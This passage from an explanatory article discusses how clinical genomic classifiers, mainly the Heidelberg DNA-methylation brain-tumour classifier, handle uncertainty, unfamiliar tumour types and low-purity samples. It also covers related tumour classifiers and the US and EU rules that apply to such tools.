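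The laboratory has to confirm the true classes of some recent inputs to find out whether accuracy has fallen. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) proposes tracking conformal coverage on such cases. In its test of kidney-disease models on patients from a different hospital dataset, coverage fell to 22–25%, against a target of 90%. One model's prediction sets still contained a single class for every patient, so their size did not reveal the drop.

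A drop in coverage from 90% to 25% shows up quickly. Among 20 confirmed cases, the number of prediction sets containing the true answer should fall from about 18 to about five. Smaller losses take longer to find. A drop from 90% to 85% equals two standard errors only after about 144 confirmed cases, which could take a laboratory years to collect for a rare tumour.

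## Genomic classifiers in clinical use and the rules they face

One classifier that identifies brain tumour types from DNA methylation is usually called the Heidelberg classifier, after the city where most of its developers work. Capper, Jones and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours* because pathologists who examine the same tumour under a microscope often disagree about its type. No single laboratory could match the amount of data collected through the classifier. Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a German industry news service, reports that it has been used to analyse more than 160,000 samples since its introduction.

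### From reference tumours to a probability

Capper and colleagues chose their tumour classes by grouping tumours with similar methylation profiles and comparing the groups with the World Health Organization's list of brain tumours. Of the resulting 82 tumour classes, 29 matched an official type exactly and five had no official counterpart. Nine more classes covered normal brain tissue and samples dominated by inflamed or reactive tissue. The reference set had 2,801 samples in 91 classes.

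Capper and colleagues required at least eight samples for each tumour class in their classifier. They saw signs of several other rare classes but had too few cases to include them, so they knew from the start that the classifier would be used on some tumours that belonged to none of its classes.

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether more than half of the DNA copies carry a methyl group at a certain site, and each path through the tests ends at one class. The forest has 10,000 trees and uses 10,000 sites, chosen from 428,799. Each tree trains on a different random selection of tumours and considers a random handful of sites at each test, so the trees make different mistakes. A class's raw score is the share of trees that vote for it.

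Raw scores aren't probabilities, and their usual level varies by class. If members of one class typically get 60% of the votes and members of another get 90%, a raw score of 0.6 is reassuring for the first class but worrying for the second. Capper and colleagues therefore fitted a multinomial logistic regression, a formula that converts the 91 raw scores into 91 probabilities. They fitted it to scores from forests that had not been trained on the tumours being scored, because a forest is overconfident about its own training examples.

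In cross-validation, where each tumour is classified by a random forest that was not trained on it, the top class was wrong for 4.28% of samples. Most errors were between closely related classes. When Capper and colleagues merged these classes into eight families and summed the probabilities within each, the error rate fell to 1.14%.

The 91 class probabilities always sum to one, as with softmax, and every tree must vote for a known class. A tumour of an unknown type can get a low top score only if its votes are spread over several classes.

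### A threshold tuned on known tumours

The classifier reports a match if the top calibrated score is at least 0.9. Capper and colleagues chose this threshold by treating the 32 reference samples that were still misclassified after the merging as samples to reject, and the other 2,769 as samples to accept.

| Threshold | Misclassified samples rejected | Correctly classified samples accepted |
|---|---|---|
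| 0.836 | 30 of 32 | 93.4% |
| 0.9 | 30 of 32 | 90% |
| 0.958 | 32 of 32 | 82.7% |

On these samples, a cutoff of 0.9 looks worse than 0.836, since it rejects about 90 more correct answers without catching any more errors. Capper and colleagues wanted high specificity because they considered a wrong class worse than no class. They didn't raise the cutoff to 0.958 because routine samples tend to be less pure and of lower quality than the reference samples, and so score lower.

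All 32 errors came from known classes, so the threshold was designed to catch ambiguous tumours, and the procedure did not measure how often it catches unknown ones. An unknown tumour that resembles a single known class could pass with a high score, as *Dietzia* reads did with the bacterial networks. To measure this directly, researchers could remove each tumour class from training in turn, as Kakabra and colleagues did with bacterial species, and count how many of its samples still score 0.9 or more.

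### The prospective test

Capper and colleagues then ran the classifier alongside the normal diagnostic work on 1,155 new tumours. Pathologists made their diagnoses without seeing the methylation results. The laboratory could not profile 51 of the tumours, mostly because the samples contained too few tumour cells or too little material, which left 1,104.

| Result | Tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|
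| Match that agreed with the pathologist | 838 | 76% |
| Match that led to a changed diagnosis | 129 | 12% |
| Match that conflicted with the final diagnosis | 10 | 1% |
| No match | 127 | 12% |

Of the 838 tumours for which the diagnoses agreed, the classifier also placed 171 in a subgroup that the microscope could not show. Of the 129 changed diagnoses, 92 also changed the tumour's grade, a measure of how aggressive it is, raising it in 53 cases and lowering it in 39. Five other centres reported results for 401 tumours, and 12% of those diagnoses changed, ranging from 6% to 25% between centres.

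These are large effects, but the test probably makes the classifier look slightly better than it is. Pathologists re-examined only the 139 tumours on which they and the classifier disagreed, so any mistake they shared would have gone unnoticed. The re-examination included reasonably independent evidence from gene sequencing and other molecular tests, but the pathologists already knew the classifier's predictions. The sample also had a high proportion of rare and difficult referrals, so an ordinary hospital might see fewer changes.

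*Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification*, by Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, describes a later German study of more than 1,200 children with blinded central pathology review. Pathologists had called 96 of the tumours high-grade gliomas, but the newest version of the classifier assigned 22% of these to lower-grade classes with a score of at least 0.9. Children whose tumours were reclassified this way did better over a median follow-up of 2.5 years, which suggests that some of them could have had gentler treatment.

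### What the unmatched tumours were

Some of the 127 unmatched tumours probably belonged to unknown types. Capper and colleagues plotted all the profiles on a map that places similar tumours together. Unmatched tumours often lay at the edges of known classes or well away from them, sometimes beside other unmatched tumours. Two neighbouring unmatched tumours came from girls and had extra copies of the same short piece of chromosome 6, which contains the gene *PLAGL1*. No other tumour in the study had this change. The newest version of the classifier has a class for embryonal tumours with extra copies of *PLAG*-family genes, so these two would probably match it.

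Many unmatched tumours are ordinary. Drexler, Brembach and colleagues (2024), in *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification*, followed 1,481 patients in Hamburg. The classifier's top score was at least 0.84 for 82.5% of them, between 0.3 and 0.84 for 12.9%, and below 0.3 for 4.6% (69 patients). The proportions were similar (78%, 17% and 5%) for the 240 children's tumours in *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*.

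Glioblastoma, a malignant brain tumour on which the classifier had trained extensively, was the most common diagnosis among the 69, accounting for 22. Samples taken after radiotherapy were more common in this group than among patients with intermediate scores, and Drexler and colleagues suspect that radiation had altered the tissue. When they reran the 69 samples through the newest version of the classifier, it suggested a class for 46, but only six scored above 0.84. Many more samples would be expected to score that high if most of the 69 had been new tumour types since added to the reference set.

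The opposite error also occurs. The ten tumours with a misleading match all scored at least 0.9, and they also often lay at the edge of the known classes or outside them on the map. A detector that measured distance from the reference samples might have caught some of them. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* (2026) compares the Heidelberg classifier with one from the US National Institutes of Health on 96 children's samples, including 11 non-tumour brain lesions. Both classifiers occasionally gave such lesions a high-confidence label.

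The 0.9 threshold detects unknown tumours only incidentally. A low score can mean a new tumour type, a damaged sample or a tumour that falls between two classes, and an unfamiliar input can still score high.

### Low tumour purity

A sample always contains some normal cells, and the methylation profile averages over all of them. Suppose a site carries a methyl group on 90% of DNA copies in the tumour and 10% in normal brain. If 70% of the cells are tumour cells, the measurement is

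$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

In a sample with only 30% tumour cells, the measured value is 0.34, so a decision tree that splits at 0.5 sends the sample down the wrong branch. As this happens at more sites, fewer trees vote for the correct class, and the score falls even though the tumour type is in the training data.

Capper and colleagues took reference DNA from areas with at least 70% tumour cells, so diluted samples differ systematically from the training data, which is a form of covariate shift. The right response is usually to find a purer piece of the tumour. The classes for normal and reactive tissue help a little, because a heavily diluted sample may match one of them. Pathologists must then recognise that the match describes the surrounding tissue and doesn't rule out a tumour.

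In Drexler and colleagues' study, tumours that scored below 0.3 had significantly lower estimated purity. Among the glioblastomas in this group, 32% showed the typical loss of chromosome 10, compared with 63% of confidently classified ones. Normal DNA may have hidden the loss, or some of these tumours may not have been typical glioblastomas.

It is unclear how pure a tumour sample needs to be. *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches* (2026) reports that the Heidelberg classifier worked robustly on small needle biopsies with a calculated cancer cell content of 53%. The paper's proposed cut-offs are exploratory because the samples came from one centre and were mostly gliomas.

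### After a "no match"

Pathologists can still use a low score. *DNA methylation as a diagnostic tool* treats scores from 0.3 to 0.9 as indeterminate and notes that they can be informative when there are few tumour cells. Pathologists can compare the highest-scoring class with the tumour's appearance and order further molecular tests. The methylation array also shows which parts of chromosomes the tumour has lost or copied, and some of these changes are characteristic of one tumour type. If these checks are inconclusive, pathologists keep the diagnosis they made from the microscope.

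In Hamburg, patients with low classifier scores waited longer for treatment decisions. The median time from surgery to a decision was 17 days for scores below 0.3 and 9 days for intermediate scores. Among glioblastoma patients, those with scores below 0.3 started further treatment after a median of 38.5 days, compared with 29 days for those with a confident match. Their median survival was also shorter, at 12 months compared with 16.

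The delay may not have caused the shorter survival, because some of these tumours had come back after earlier treatment, which itself points to a worse prognosis. Drexler and colleagues still recommend planning treatment as early as possible when a tumour looks like glioblastoma under the microscope. When a classifier abstains on a fast-growing tumour, the wait for review should therefore be considered along with the price of another test.

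### The 2026 version

Sill and colleagues trained version 12.8 on 7,495 profiles in 184 subclasses, about twice the 91 classes of the earlier version. The subclasses belong to classes, families and superfamilies. The software adds up probabilities at each level, so it can place a tumour in a family with confidence even when the subclass is uncertain, much as Taxonova can name a genus without naming the species. They keep the 0.9 threshold and apply it at the family level. In cross-validation, the top subclass was correct for 95% of samples.

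Researchers found many of the new types by looking for clusters among uploaded tumours that the old version could not classify, so abstention also helped define new classes. This method works only if laboratories share their data and enough similar tumours go unclassified to form a cluster.

To compare versions, Sill and colleagues selected 97,213 samples that the new version scored at 0.7 or higher. The old version reached 0.7 on 82% of them. This comparison can't show how much better the new version is, because the selection guarantees it a 100% success rate and excludes any tumour that only the old version could classify. It is more useful for examining the 17,464 samples that scored below 0.7 in the old version. The new version assigned about 24% of these to common types of glioblastoma or to IDH-mutant astrocytoma, another well-known glioma, so at least that share were familiar types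 that the old version had failed to recognise confidently.

Sill and colleagues think few clearly distinct types remain undiscovered. They estimate that, at 1,236 new samples a month, finding ten cases of a typical rare subclass takes 2.9 years, or about one case in 4,300 samples. At that rate, finding ten cases of a type ten times rarer would take decades. They also acknowledge that low- and middle-income countries are under-represented, so a type that is more common there could easily be missing.

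A new version of a classifier can change a patient's result even if the tumour has not changed. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH-Mutant Gliomas* (2026) therefore recommends that every report state the classifier version. Rerunning an uncertain case's stored profile through a new version takes little effort and may settle the diagnosis years later.

### Sparse profiles and mixed platforms

An array measures the same sites in every sample, but the process takes days. Nanopore sequencers read DNA as it passes through tiny pores and can detect methyl groups directly, so results start to arrive within minutes. A short run covers only a small, random selection of sites. If it covered 0.5% of them, only about 50 of the forest's 10,000 sites would have data.

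Sturgeon, a neural network that classifies brain tumours during surgery, is built for sparse methylation profiles. Its developers trained it on sparse profiles simulated from complete array profiles, so it learned to work with whichever sites are present. According to *Ultra-fast deep-learned CNS tumour classification during surgery*, it gave a correct diagnosis within 40 minutes of starting sequencing for 45 of 50 stored samples and abstained on the other five. During 25 operations, it was correct in 18 cases and did not reach its confidence threshold in the other seven.

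All 18 confident answers given during surgery were correct, but a classifier whose confident answers are wrong 15% of the time would still get all 18 right about one time in 20. A surgeon may remove more or less tissue because of the answer, so a confident error during surgery would be harder to correct than one in a report that arrives days later.

Yuan, Jugas and colleagues (2025), in *crossNN is an explainable framework for cross-platform DNA methylation-based classification of tumors*, take a similar approach to data from different machines. *DNA methylation profiling enables subclassification of mucinous ovarian carcinoma* (2026) applies their method to ovarian tumours and describes how the network is trained. The training program hides a random 99.5% of the sites in each example, leaving about 2,000 of 400,000, and hides different sites each time so that the network can't come to depend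 on a few.

Like training on simulated sequencing errors, masking prepares the network for imperfect measurements but not for an unfamiliar tumour type.

The researchers chose the confidence cut-offs using 5,379 independent cases from several platforms. For each platform, they found the cut-off that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity, then manually chose 0.2 for nanopore data and 0.6 for arrays. Cases scoring below these values count as "not classifiable". If the scores were calibrated probabilities, a prediction with a score of 0.2 would have an 80% chance of being wrong. The low cut-off makes sense only because the network is underconfident on sparse profiles, so a crossNN score of 0.6 is not equivalent to a Heidelberg score of 0.6.

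Adding sensitivity and specificity also weights a wrong answer and a needless abstention equally, which few doctors would accept. As with the Heidelberg classifier, the procedure measures errors between known types.

Later tests on routine samples have given weaker results than the early ones. *Methylation profiling*, a dataset record for 205 brain tumours measured on the latest arrays, reports that crossNN was both correct and confident for 76.1% of them. *Neurooncology*, a 2026 review of the field, describes a much larger validation of MNP-Flex, a classifier that has the same 184 subclasses as version 12.8 and accepts data from different machines. Its developers tested it on more than 78,000 samples from five sequencing technologies. The accompanying nanopore workflow, tested on 301 samples, takes 30–40 hours from tissue to full report. The review still advises caution before widespread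 use, partly because nanopore sequencing makes systematic errors.

### When nobody learns the right answer

In cancer of unknown primary, doctors find cancer that has spread but cannot find where it started. The starting point guides the choice of drugs, and a classifier can estimate it from the tumour's DNA or RNA. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on these patients is nearly impossible because doctors often never find the true origin.

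Developers therefore train and test on tumours of known origin. Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning for genetics-based classification and treatment response prediction in cancer of unknown primary*, trained the classifier OncoNPC on 36,445 tumours of 22 types, using the panels of cancer genes that hospitals already sequence. Its predictions had a probability of at least 0.9 for 65% of held-out tumours of known origin, but for only 41% of 971 tumours of unknown origin. The drop suggests that the tumours of unknown origin differ from the training data, as expected given that doctors had already failed to identify their origin.

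Moon and colleagues had no true labels, so they looked for indirect evidence that the predictions were correct. At any given time, patients whose first treatment happened to suit the predicted cancer had about a third of the death rate of other patients. This supports the predictions, but the treatments were not randomly assigned. Doctors may have guessed the origin correctly when a tumour looked typical, and typical tumours may respond better to treatment.

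A similar program, GDD-ENS, averages the predictions of several neural networks. *Deep-Learning Model for Tumor-Type Prediction Using Targeted Clinical Genomic Sequencing Data* (Darmofal et al., 2024) reports 93% accuracy for its high-confidence predictions across 38 cancer types. That figure also comes from tumours of known type, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on tumours whose origin nobody can establish.

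In *Generalising uncertainty improves accuracy and safety of deep learning analytics*, MacDonald, Foley and colleagues (2023) studied how model confidence changes when the data shift. They trained four models on gene expression from 8,202 primary tumours of 32 types, then tested the models on 1,332 samples from other sources. Most of these samples were metastases, and some were of types absent from training. The models were an ordinary residual network, the same network with Monte Carlo dropout, a version that added spectral normalization, and an ensemble of the normalized networks.

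On familiar data, all four models were about 97% accurate. On shifted samples of known types, accuracy fell to 80% for the ordinary network and 82% for the ensemble. The ensemble was much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary network. The normalized network's ECE was also 0.05.

Spectral normalization seems to have helped more here than in the bacterial tests. One possible reason is that this network has the residual connections the theory requires. Another is that gene expression data are continuous measurements, for which distance is easier to define than for strings of letters.

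Cancer types missing from training were harder. Every model labeled all 40 samples of acral melanoma, which grows on palms, soles and nail beds, as ordinary skin melanoma, with very little uncertainty. All three samples of fibrolamellar carcinoma, a rare liver cancer, were labeled as the common liver cancer, but the normalized network and the ensemble gave much less certain predictions than the ordinary network (median entropies of 1.8 and 1.5, compared with 0.1).

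MacDonald and colleagues found no strong evidence of "silent catastrophic failure", because most of the confident errors had a sensible biological explanation. Nearly every near-OOD error has such an explanation, but it can still be harmful. Some pancreatic neuroendocrine tumours, for instance, were confidently labelled as pancreatic adenocarcinoma. The two cancers start in the same organ, but doctors treat them differently.

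The study also measured how much accuracy drops when a certainty threshold is reused on shifted data. The threshold is set so that the predictions accepted on the development data reach a target accuracy, such as 98.5%. Averaged over targets from 97.5% to 99%, accuracy dropped by 9.2 percentage points for the ordinary network and 4.3 for the normalized one. This measure ignores how many samples each model rejects, so a model could do well on it by abstaining on most of the new data, and a hospital would need to see the rejection rate too.

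### Rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates classifiers that companies sell as medical devices. Many hospital tests are instead laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased in device regulation for these tests. A federal court in Texas struck it down on 31 March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it that September.

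Laboratories that run their own tests must follow the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, the federal law on laboratory quality. Before reporting patients' results, they must establish a test's accuracy, precision, analytical sensitivity and other properties. They can do this entirely with samples from known classes, so a classifier could meet the requirements without anyone checking how it handles a tumour or bacterium outside those classes.

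The FDA's December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans lets a company describe future updates to a device in its original application. The company lists the changes, assesses their risks, and explains how it will collect data and retrain and test the model. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Retraining on more examples of the same tumours would fit such a plan more easily than adding dozens of new tumour types, which might change the test's intended use.

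In January 2025, the FDA issued broader draft guidance that covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device. It recommends that companies show how their data represent the intended patients, report performance for relevant subgroups with confidence intervals, and plan how to monitor performance after release. These intervals show how precisely a company has measured average performance, so a doctor can't use them to judge whether one patient's tumour is unlike the training data. FDA guidance is also not legally binding, so companies would not have to follow even an explicit recommendation to detect OOD inputs.

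### Rules in the European Union

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers tests on samples from the body, including the software that interprets them. It puts tests for diagnosing cancer in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, and an independent organisation has to assess such a test before a company can sell it. The company must provide evidence of the test's analytical and clinical performance and keep collecting performance data after release. Hospitals can make and use their own tests under less strict conditions. The distinction matters for the Heidelberg classifier, which began as a free research tool. Gesundheitsindustrie BW reports that a spin-off company has offered it as a diagnostic tool since 2022.

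The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it treats AI in a diagnostic product as high-risk if the product needs an independent assessment, so a commercial tumour classifier would normally qualify. The deadline for AI in regulated products such as diagnostics has moved to 2 August 2028.

Several of these duties relate to distribution shift. Training data must be sufficiently representative and reflect the setting where people will use the system. The system must stay appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and the provider must monitor it after release. The people who oversee it must be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance.

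None of these American or European texts specifically requires OOD detection. The AI Act's provisions on robustness and human oversight come closest, and a company could use a detector to help meet them. It could also argue that sample quality checks and a pathologist's review of every result are enough. Laboratories largely rely on these two safeguards when they use the methylation classifier today.
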